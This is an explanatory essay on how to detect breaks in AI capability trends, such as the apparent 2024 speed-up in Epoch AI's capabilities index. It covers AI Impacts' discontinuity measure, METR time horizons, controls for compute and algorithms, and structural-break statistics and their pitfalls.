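# Detecting Discontinuities in AI Progress After Accounting for Compute, Data and Research Effort

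## What a discontinuity is and which inputs drive AI progress

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence by giving successive models the same tests and plotting the scores against time. A discontinuity, or break, is a departure from the earlier trend that is too large to be noise. Forecasters care about breaks because most forecasts of AI extend a past trend. Breaks also matter to people worried about AI safety, because a sudden acceleration is roughly what one would expect if AI systems took over much of the research that improves them. But scores can also rise faster simply because developers spend more on computing power, data and staff, and these cases cannot be told apart on a plot against calendar time.

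A change in 2024 has become the standard example. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, combines the results of many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Readers disagree on what this shows. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises the possibility that the change is a measurement artefact. Others suspect that laboratories were scaling up a new and expensive method from a small base, which would produce a fast rise that eventually stops.

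### Jumps, bends and smooth acceleration

Three invented series, each with one reading a year, show the shapes that people tend to lump together as "a speed-up".

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 26 | 28 | 30 |
| Bend | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Smooth acceleration | 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 31 |

A jump is a shift in level, after which the old slope may resume. In the jump example, the score rises by 10 in year 4 and then goes back to gaining 2 a year. A bend is a lasting change of slope. The score in the table gains 2 a year up to year 3 and 4 a year from then on. Its slope ratio is the slope after the break date divided by the slope before it, which is 2. Epoch AI's finding about 2024 concerns a bend.

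Smooth acceleration has no break date. Suppose a score rises by 1 point in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on up to 6 in the sixth. An analyst who drew two straight lines meeting at year 3 would get slopes of 2 and 5, and might report that progress became two and a half times faster that year. Progress did speed up, but the date comes from the choice to draw two lines. Because growth can be very fast without a break, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on forecasts of advanced AI, distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from a fast but continuous one. It also notes that world economic output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising.

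Whether a series has a break also depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Suppose a quantity doubles every year: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. On a linear scale it looks flat and then steep, and can appear to bend around the fourth point. Its base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which form a straight line. If y = y₀e^(gt), then ln y = ln y₀ + gt, so the slope on a log scale is the growth rate g. Steady exponential growth therefore has no break on a log scale. A bend on a log scale means that the growth rate changed, for example from doubling every year to doubling every six months.

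Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity can depend entirely on which curve is used to extrapolate the earlier trend. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* looked at record times for travelling round the Earth. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 came 1 year early if travel times are extrapolated in a straight line, and 27.5 years early if their logarithm is used instead. The straight line is a poor choice because it would eventually have predicted negative travel times. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) looked at the steamship Great Eastern, built in 1858, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of the usual linear or exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

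### Measuring a break in years

Counting a break in years of early arrival is the method of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that went looking for abrupt progress in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) computes the size of a discontinuity as

size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and the trend had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention then reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts (2019) explains that, because elapsed time is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once does not count as a discontinuity. The past rate is the average rate between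 the first and last points of the stretch that a researcher takes as the current trend, not the slope of a line of best fit. The result therefore depends a good deal on judgement about where the trend starts and what shape it has.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least 10 years substantial and one of at least 100 years large. A point can lie far from a trend line just because the earlier data fit the line poorly, so AI Impacts also labels a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the past trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation.

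The investigation covers 21 case studies and 38 trends. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial discontinuity, and 15 had a large one. Only 12 trends had a large discontinuity that passed the robustness test, and ten events account for all of these. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. They increased the energy released per weight of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of earlier progress would have. The first transatlantic telegraph cable also caused a large discontinuity.

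AI Impacts describes its frequencies, including the 20 in 38, as a loose upper bound, so they shouldn't be read as the chance that an ordinary technology will jump. It collected around ninety suggestions of possibly discontinuous change by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching the web for images of abrupt graphs, and it chose among them without a formal procedure. The frequency also seems to depend on the kind of metric. Among simple features of products, such as the size of ships, 13 of 16 trends had a substantial discontinuity. Among measures closer to what a product is for, such as cotton ginned per person per day, 2 of 6 did, and none of the discontinuities was large. Six trends is a small sample, but AI benchmarks are more like this second group than like ship size. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also by AI Impacts, finds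 no convincing argument that a large discontinuity is more likely for advanced AI than the very low base rate for all technologies, and leaves the question open.

These base rates concern jumps, and the method can almost completely miss a bend. If the slope of a series doubles, the series gains one extra year of progress at the old rate each year. Since AI Impacts compares each new record with the previous one, and AI records come months apart, no single model has to arrive more than a few months early. The 2024 change in the ECI would score close to zero. AI Impacts did note bends when it came across them. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a new material in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Flight airspeed records rose by 16 miles per hour a year before a flight in 1956 and by 129 miles per hour a year after it. Grace notes that a jump is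 often the start of faster growth, which makes bends look common among the listed cases, but nobody on the project counted them systematically.

Two of the 21 case studies come from AI. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling competition in 2012, mislabelled 16.4% of images, while every entry in the two previous years had mislabelled at least 25%. Many people remember it as the moment when deep learning took off. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that it was worth 3 years of progress on the raw error rate, 4 on its logarithm and 6 on its reciprocal, all below the 10-year threshold. I would not rely heavily on this result, though, because the competition had run for only two years before AlexNet, and almost any curve fits two points.

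Computer chess has a longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into a measure of playing strength. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no discontinuity of 10 years or more in these ratings between 1984 and 2018, but it did find a four-year one in 2008. That year, the association moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times the memory, and a strong new program, Rybka 3, overtook its predecessor. Two other rating lists that had kept their old hardware also rose sharply when Rybka 3 appeared. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the jumps on the other two lists. So the new hardware explains about 120 points and the new program explains the rest, a separation that few later cases in AI allow so clearly.

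No one has made the same separation for Go. AI Impacts once listed a particularly important project on whether recent Go programs were a discontinuity in Elo rating "adjusted for hardware", as quoted by Sempere. The adjustment could be large. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a professional player in 2015, ran in its largest version on 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary ones, far more than any earlier Go program had reported, and hardware alone raised its rating from about 2,200 to above 3,000. None of the 21 case studies covers Go. The 2021 version of AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018) no longer lists the Go project, but it still includes one to divide the yearly improvement in one field of AI between hardware and software.

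### The two main yardsticks

General-purpose models have no Elo rating from head-to-head games that covers everything they do, and a single benchmark stops being informative once models score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by stitching many benchmarks together. Their method, which underlies the ECI, borrows from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

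expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With α = 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units, 98% at four and 99% at five. Near the top, an extra unit of capability raises the score by only about one percentage point, so a large break in capability could barely change the score on an easy test.

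A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared, because other models' scores link the benchmarks. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so a bend in capability over time cannot come from an assumption about either. The current version of the index adds Bayesian modelling, which carries uncertainty through to the results, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

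The units are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every C and D leaves each predicted score unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI fixes the public scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 means nothing on its own, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns, but shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change the ratio of two slopes, so "almost twice as fast" is meaningful. Critics of the scale start from the fact that a nonlinear transformation would change that ratio.

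*Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, used the straight-line rise of chess ratings to argue that exponential growth in inputs sometimes produces less than exponential growth in performance. Some readers replied that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Both descriptions fit because a fixed gap in Elo corresponds to fixed odds of winning, so a constant yearly gain in rating multiplies the odds by a constant factor. The ECI has the same structure, because each extra unit of capability multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark by e^α.

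The other yardstick has a unit that people can picture. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete, counting length in human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, it pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It runs each AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. It then fits a logistic curve to that agent's successes and failures. With t for the task's length and h for the agent's horizon, the curve has the form

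probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

The probability of success is 50% at t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The steepness β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. If β were 0.7 with logarithms to base 2, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about half an hour.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the time agents spend on them, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present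 tasks, which limits how well the horizon can measure the newest models.

METR compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves for the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. Analysts therefore usually look for breaks in the logarithm of the horizon, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does. On that scale, the two measures are fairly closely related. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), and when the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

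### The inputs

Hernandez and Brown (2020) attribute AI progress to algorithmic innovation, data and the compute (number of arithmetic operations) available for training. Inference compute and researcher-years must also be counted. Inference compute is what a model uses when it runs, and reasoning models use a lot of it because they write at length before they answer. Researcher-years are the total working time that people put into a field or laboratory, and they matter because finding better algorithms takes research.

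The choice among these quantities affects the answer because they grow at different speeds. According to November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running AI agents was growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, and total compute capacity by a factor of 2.6. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing by a factor of 4 a year, and OpenAI's by a factor of 3.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than the other inputs. Hernandez and Brown define it as the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a past level of performance. Matching AlexNet took 44 times less training compute in 2019 than in 2012, while the original Moore's law, the historical pace of improvement in chips, would have produced an 11-fold gain over the same years. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that algorithms contributed a smaller share in an earlier period, with gains 50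 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

With these pieces one can write capability as a function of its inputs:

C(t) = f(F(t), I(t), N(t), A(t))

Here F is training compute, I is inference compute, N is data and A is the quality of the algorithms. Researcher-years enter indirectly because, together with compute for experiments, they raise A over time. Controlling for inputs means estimating f, calculating the capability that the measured inputs predict at each date, and looking for a break in the difference between observed and predicted capability. If C(t) bends but the difference does not, the inputs explain the bend. If the difference also bends, something outside the measured inputs has changed, which might be a new algorithm, an unrecorded input or a fault in the scale used to measure capability.

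Ho and colleagues use a simple version with one measured input:

C = k ln F + b

The constant k is the capability gained per unit of log compute, and b stands for algorithmic quality. In practice, b captures everything other than training compute, including better data and longer reasoning at inference. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across families of Llama models, which Meta trained at several sizes with the same recipe within each family. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.30 a year, equivalent to a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. That figure is uncertain, with central estimates ranging from fourfold to twentyfold a year depending on the Llama family used.

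Taking the rate of change of both sides gives

yearly gain in C = k × (yearly growth in ln F) + yearly gain in b

Suppose training compute had been tripling every year and then began to grow ninefold every year. The compute term would double, from about 0.18 to 0.37 a year. But if b kept rising by 0.30 a year, total progress would go from about 0.48 to 0.67 a year, a slope ratio of only 1.4. Compute growth would have to speed up much more to double the overall slope on its own. Faster input growth can explain a bend only if the speed-up is large enough to produce the observed change in slope.

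An analyst could also try to control for algorithms by using effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If E is that gain, then b = k ln E and the equation becomes C = k ln(F × E). Because the analyst calculates E from C, capability plotted against the logarithm of effective compute always follows a straight line. This control would therefore hide a real algorithmic breakthrough. It would also hide the effect of AI systems that do research, since their work would appear as faster growth in E. An independent measure of algorithmic progress avoids the circularity, but the right controls still depend on the question. To test whether more spending caused the speed-up, for example, an analyst would hold compute and staff fixed and let algorithms vary.

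## How to test a trend for a break

Analysts can test either raw capability scores or scores with the effect of compute removed, to check whether a change in slope is larger than noise would produce. Economists developed most of these statistical tests for quantities such as national output, which agencies measure at regular intervals for decades. Capability scores are scarcer and messier, so the standard tests can give misleading results if analysts don't adapt them.

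### A break at a known date

The Chow test is for an analyst who knows in advance when a change would have happened, for instance because a law took effect on a certain day. It compares a single straight line through all the points with two separate lines, one for the points before the date and one for the points after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether they fit better by more than chance would allow. In the notation of *Early-Warning Signals of Political Risk in Stablecoin Markets* (2025), which looks for breaks in cryptocurrency data,

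F = [(SSR₀ − SSR₁) ÷ q] ÷ [SSR₁ ÷ (T − 2q)]

SSR₀ is the sum of squared residuals (the squared vertical distances from the points to the line) for the single line, and SSR₁ is the same sum for the two lines. T is the number of observations, and q is the number of parameters that may change, which is 2 here because a line has an intercept and a slope. The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, and the bottom is the noise that remains.

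Suppose an analyst has 17 models, with SSR₀ = 60 and SSR₁ = 36. Then F = (24 ÷ 2) ÷ (36 ÷ 13) = 4.3. If there were no break, and the errors were independent and normally distributed, F would exceed 3.81 only 5% of the time. The analyst would therefore report a break at the 5% level.

### Searching for the date

Analysts usually don't know the break date in advance, as *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) points out. Calculating F for every possible date and reporting the largest value raises the false positive rate, because each date has a 5% chance of a false positive. With ten independent dates, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real increase is smaller, but it is still large. Choosing the date from a chart has the same effect, because someone who notices a kink in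 April 2024 and then runs a Chow test for that month has already searched the other dates by eye.

The Quandt–Andrews test corrects for the search. Quandt proposed in 1960 to use the largest statistic over all candidate dates, and the work on its distribution culminated in a general treatment by Andrews in 1993, according to Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. The version based on F is

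sup-F = the largest F(τ), for τ between ε and 1 − ε

where τ is the position of the break as a fraction of the sample. The trimming ε, often 15%, excludes dates near either end, where a line through two or three points would fit almost perfectly. As *sysbreak* (2026), a paper on software for such tests, explains, the distribution without a break depends only on the trimming, the number of breaks and the number of parameters that may change. These are the 5% critical values for large samples, with 15% trimming for the search:

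| Parameters that may change | Date fixed in advance (Chow) | Date found by search (sup-F) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 8.68 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 5.86 |

The F of 4.3 in the example would be significant if the analyst had fixed the break date beforehand, but not if the analyst had found it by searching.

### Several breaks and segmented regression

A series can have more than one break. The method of Bai and Perron (1998) considers every way of cutting the series into a given number of segments, fits each segment, and keeps the cuts with the lowest total squared error. This is quicker than it sounds because a computer can fit each possible segment once and then look for the best combination. A series of T points contains at most T(T + 1)/2 segments, or 153 for 17 points.

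The analyst must also decide how many breaks to allow. Bai and Perron's tests compare no breaks with an unknown number up to some maximum, and weight the results so that options with many breaks don't dominate. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends always taking the critical values from a bootstrap. This method generates many artificial series without the break and records the size of the test statistic for each one.

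Casini and Perron report that the shortcut of finding breaks one at a time can fail for breaks in a linear trend, which is the usual case in AI. Short series also make the noise hard to estimate. With 17 points and 15% trimming, a segment may contain only three models, and fitting a line to three points leaves one degree of freedom for estimating the noise.

Analysts of AI progress mostly use segmented regression instead. It forces the two lines to meet, so it describes a bend without a jump:

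y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ) + error

The slope is b before the break date τ and b + c after it. For its analysis of the ECI, Epoch AI tried 5,000 candidate dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates and kept the one with the smallest squared error. It then compared the result with a single line using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

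BIC = n ln(SSR ÷ n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of points and k the number of parameters, including the break date, and a lower BIC is better. With 17 points, a bend adds two parameters and so a penalty of 2 × ln 17 = 5.7. It must reduce the squared error by at least 28% to lower the BIC. The Akaike criterion (AIC) is similar, but its penalty is only 2 per parameter.

An analyst who chooses by BIC or AIC will probably find breaks in short series more often than one who uses sup-F at the 5% level, because neither criterion is set to keep false positives at 5%. For a bend in 17 points, BIC selects two segments once F exceeds about 5.5, and AIC does so at about 3.7, which is below even the Chow threshold. The sup-F threshold for one changing parameter is 8.68, though the comparison is rough because Andrews's table isn't designed for trends.

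Epoch AI's fit clears all of these thresholds. Its published BIC and AIC values imply that adding the bend cut the squared error by about 42%, giving an F of about 10. But the single line already fit well, explaining about 94% of the variation in the scores, and the bend raised this to 96.5%.

Fitted break dates are much less certain than they look. Epoch AI's main estimate was a single day, 8 April 2024, but when it repeatedly resampled its data and refitted the trend, the 90% interval for the break date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

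The requirement that the lines meet can also put the date in the wrong place. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a fitted bend in METR's time horizons falls in February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first model to use chains of reasoning natively, in September. But suppose the truth is a jump of size J at time τ, followed by a steeper slope. The new line, extended backwards, meets the old one at

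τ − J ÷ (new slope − old slope)

When a trend jumps up and steepens at the same time, the old and new lines cross before the change, and a fit without a jump tends to put its bend near that crossing. For example, Epoch AI's September 2026 figures for the ECI give separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with slopes of about 14.2 and 6.4 points a year. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning trend was already 4.7 points higher. The gap grows by 7.8 points a year, so the lines cross about 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models came out. A fitted bend in early 2024 is therefore compatible with a change that happened in September. However, the LessWrong post also notes that several models without native reasoning are on METR's faster trend, which a jump in September would not explain.

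### Breaks and random drift

All of the tests so far treat the trend as a fixed line with noise around it. In such a series, a model that scores above the line has no effect on the next one. A random walk with drift behaves differently:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + εₜ

The series gains μ per step on average, but each shock ε permanently shifts its level. After n steps, the shocks have pushed it away from its expected path by about √n times the size of a typical shock. It can stay above or below a straight line for a long time, and often looks as though its slope has changed.

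Suppose each new record adds 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that neither figure changes over 16 records. About 10% of the time, the last eight records will add at least twice as many points as the first eight. An analyst who can choose where to split the records will see a doubling more often.

A steady trend with one break can also be mistaken for a random walk in the standard tests, as Perron (1989) showed in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*. Once Perron allowed for breaks at the 1929 crash or the 1973 oil shock, most of the American economic series in the study no longer looked like random walks. Zivot and Andrews (1992) objected that Perron had picked these dates with knowledge of the data. When they searched for the dates instead, the evidence against random walks became weaker for many of the series.

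It isn't obvious whether shocks to AI progress are permanent or temporary, and real series probably contain both. A better training method benefits every later model, so its effect on the frontier should be permanent, as in a random walk. A score inflated by a lucky evaluation is ordinary noise. One check is to test the gains between successive records, because permanent shocks don't accumulate in the gains and a bend in the trend becomes a shift in the average gain. This test has little power when there are only a dozen or so gains. Lucky evaluations also distort it, since one inflated score makes one gain too large and the next too small.

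### Where AI data break the assumptions

The most obvious difficulty is the small number of data points, because the tabulated critical values assume large samples. Epoch AI's series had 149 models, but only 17 set a new record. METR based its original suggestion that growth in time horizons had sped up in 2024 on six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*.

The records are also not independent, because a frontier series is a running maximum and can never fall. A model whose score is too high by chance is more likely to enter the series, and it then keeps out later models that are slightly better but have accurate scores. The maximum also depends on how many models developers release. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.9 above. If developers released four times as many models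 of the same average quality, the frontier would rise for a while with no improvement in the typical model.

Record-setting models are released at uneven intervals. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, no model beat GPT-4 between March 2023 and the end of February 2024, but 13 reasoning models set records in the 21 months from September 2024. An ordinary regression weights every record equally, so the busy period affects the fit far more than the quiet one. It also has almost no data for detecting a break during the quiet period.

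Errors are correlated because many models are scored on the same benchmarks and successive models from one laboratory share data and methods. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, 17 points give about as much information about an average as six independent ones. The errors also vary in size, which a standard fit ignores. In Epoch AI's earlier series, the 90% interval for Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, runs from 82 to 110, while the interval for o1 runs from 140 to 144.

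Finally, the explanatory variable is time, which always rises, whereas much of the theory behind these tests assumes explanatory variables without a trend. Casini and Perron describe ways to extend the theory to variables with a trend, but they warn that a common approximation for the uncertainty of a break date works poorly when the break is a change in the slope of a linear trend.

### Remedies

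Simulation can replace the tables of critical values. The analyst generates many series that have no break but share the awkward features of the real data, including its release dates, correlated errors and running maximum. The analyst then runs the same search for a break on each series and counts how often it finds one at least as large as the one found in the real data. Resampling the actual models, as Epoch AI did, instead tests whether the result depends on a few of them. The two-segment fit had the better AIC in 90% of Epoch's resamples and the better BIC in about 80%, which shows that it doesn't. These figures don't imply a false positive rate of 10 or 20%, because every resample came from data that may contain a break.

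Predicting new data is a more direct check, because an extra parameter improves predictions only if it captures a pattern that continues. In its April 2026 report on whether AI had accelerated, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and measured how well each predicted the rest. It then added one observation to the early part and repeated the test. The eight included smoothly accelerating curves, such as exponential and hyperbolic ones, so a line with a bend could not predict best merely because a single straight line was too simple. Epoch AI chose its main measure, the prediction error over the next six months, before comparing the curves.

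Epoch AI also tested whether the ranking depended on single observations by dropping each one in turn. It counted a curve among the best if that curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test. To deal with uneven release dates, it also ran versions that filled in a value for every day between records. Daily values stop a burst of releases from looking like faster progress, but they contain no new information. Treating a thousand of them as independent observations in the Chow formula would make almost any bend look significant.

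Another safeguard is to run the same test at placebo dates, when nothing is supposed to have happened, and see whether the suspected date stands out. If half of the placebo dates produce a slope ratio near 2, a ratio of 2 at the suspected date is weak evidence of a break. A short series allows only a handful of placebo dates that don't overlap, so this check is better for flagging a doubtful result than for estimating precise probabilities.

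To find out when a break would have become visible, the analyst has to refit the trend at each past date using only the data available then. Ho and colleagues did part of this for September 2024. They fitted a straight line to the frontier models released by then, and it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. A strict version of the test would also re-estimate the capability scores at each date, because later benchmarks and models change the scores of earlier models.

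A prediction published before the outcome avoids these problems. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, fitted to data from 1 September 2026, projected a record of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, at the top edge of the interval (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). One model at the edge is weak evidence of a new break. Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), and some of the six-point gap between the projection and the score could come from that change. The new scores are sensitive to how perfect benchmark results are treated, according to Tim H (2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*).

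### How often a detector raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested a break detector on artificial data with a known acceleration. The simulated models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, the rate they had measured for real frontier models, until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027. After that date, it rose two, four or eight times faster, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at its old pace.

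In a typical run, they spread 600 models evenly over ten years, added random noise to their capabilities, and tested each on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They removed scores below 5% or above 95% and gave the detector only the rest. From these scores, the detector estimated the models' capabilities, identified the frontier, and fitted two lines to it, with the break date also estimated from the data. It reported an acceleration if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a threshold, which was 2 in their main example.

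When noise was moderate and every model was on the faster trend, the detector found a twofold speed-up within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration had little effect. A fourfold speed-up took only slightly less time to find than a twofold or eightfold one.

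The detector also raised false alarms in artificial data with no break, 38% of the time on average and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. An alarm can multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6. If an acceleration had a 10% chance beforehand, an alarm raises that to at most about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the detector only for flagging cases that deserve further investigation.

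Detecting a break early requires fitting a line to a short final segment, which also makes false alarms more likely. If models appear at a steady rate and their errors are independent, halving the length of the segment makes the standard error of its slope about 2.8 times larger. Two unusually strong releases at the end can then make the slope appear to have doubled. A higher threshold, or a rule that the steeper slope must persist for several more months, would prevent many false alarms but delay the detection of real breaks.

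Breaks are probably harder to detect in real data than in the simulation. The simulated models had independent errors and arrived at a steady average rate of 60 a year. Real reasoning models set a record about once every seven or eight weeks, so three months add only one or two frontier points. The simulation also assumed a single sharp break, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary that real accelerations may be more gradual.

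When Ho and colleagues ran the detector on real scores, it put the break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95. That is just below the threshold of 2, so the detector would not have reported the acceleration that has become the standard example, although it would have with a threshold of 1.9. This sensitivity to the threshold is a good reason to report the estimated ratio with its uncertainty instead of a yes or no.

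### A worked example from the ECI

The apparent size of a jump depends on the trend used as the baseline. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released on 20 June 2024) scores 130.0 and o1 (released on 17 December 2024) scores 142.7, a gain of 12.7 points in about half a year. That gain equals about 2.1 years of progress on Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models, which rises by 6 points a year, but 0.9 years on its trend for reasoning models, which rises by 14 points a year.

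AI Impacts' measure subtracts the time that passed. By that measure, o1 arrived 1.6 years early on the slower trend and 0.4 years early on the faster one. This choice of baseline trend matters more than the uncertainty in o1's score. The score's 90% interval runs from 140.9 to 143.7, so at 6 points a year the gain equals 1.8 to 2.3 years of progress.

The measured rate before a break depends on where the analyst starts. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the frontier gained 3.8 points over the 1.27 years between it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3 points a year. Epoch AI's older series, which starts in December 2021, rose 8.3 points a year before its break.

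| How the rate was obtained | Points per year | Years of progress in 12.7 points | 14 ÷ rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints, GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Non-reasoning trend, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Older series, from December 2021 to the break | 8.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Reasoning trend, from September 2024 | 14 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Depending on the baseline, progress became 1.7 to 4.7 times faster. The largest figure is the least reliable because it comes from only two models. GPT-4's 90% interval is 120.8 to 130.1, which allows a slope between zero and about 7 points a year. GPT-4 also held the record for almost a year, which suggests it was unusually far ahead when it came out. A window that starts with an exceptionally good model makes the progress that follows look slow.

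Epoch AI re-estimated the index between the two tables, but this explains little of the difference between 3 and 8.3. Using GPT-4's older score of 125.8 would give 3.3 points a year over the same period. Most of the difference comes from the 15 months before GPT-4, when the older series rises from 104.0 for Gopher to 125.8 for GPT-4, or about 17 points a year. The slope of 8.3 therefore combines a period of fast growth with a slower one.

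This makes GPT-4's release an awkward placebo date. Measured between endpoints, progress slowed by a factor of about five in March 2023, roughly as much as it later sped up. The early scores are very uncertain, so part of the slowdown may not be real. But if it was real, the change in 2024 could be a return to an earlier pace. A model with one bend cannot represent progress that was fast, then slow, then fast again, and 17 points are too few to estimate two breaks with any confidence.

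Ho and colleagues also found a smaller break when they used a longer window. They estimated a slope ratio of 1.95 using models from 2023 onwards. When they added the sparse data from 2019 to 2022, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

A single entry near the break may also matter. The older table lists one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google DeepMind model, with a score of 132.3 and a date in May 2024. The newer table lists two versions, one from May at 127.2 and one from September at 132.7. Making the same split in the older table would lower its frontier during the summer of 2024 and probably move the fitted break later, closer to the release of the first reasoning models.

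## The case that AI progress sped up in 2024

The simplest reading of the 2024 change is that AI progress sped up. On this view, the best models gained more capability per calendar year after the change than before it, whatever the cause.

Measuring progress over calendar time is useful to anyone who has to be ready for a capability by a certain date. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at an ECI score 15 points above the current best. The best score would reach that level in two and a half years if it rose 6 points a year, but in about 13 months if it rose 14 points a year. Legislators and safety researchers would have less time to prepare in the second case even if the extra speed came entirely from larger budgets.

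### Two slopes in the capabilities index

Epoch AI's first analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.85. Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by resampling the models and refitting the trend. The 90% interval was 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope, 13 to 18 for the later one, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio. This is fairly strong evidence of a speed-up, but its size is uncertain.

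Epoch AI also reports a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the bend over a single straight line. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would now give the bend a probability of about 85%. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation treats the 17 frontier scores as independent.

The scores for models from before 2023 are a weak point, since few benchmarks cover those models. Epoch AI says its conclusions don't change substantially without these scores, and it leaves them out of its later analysis.

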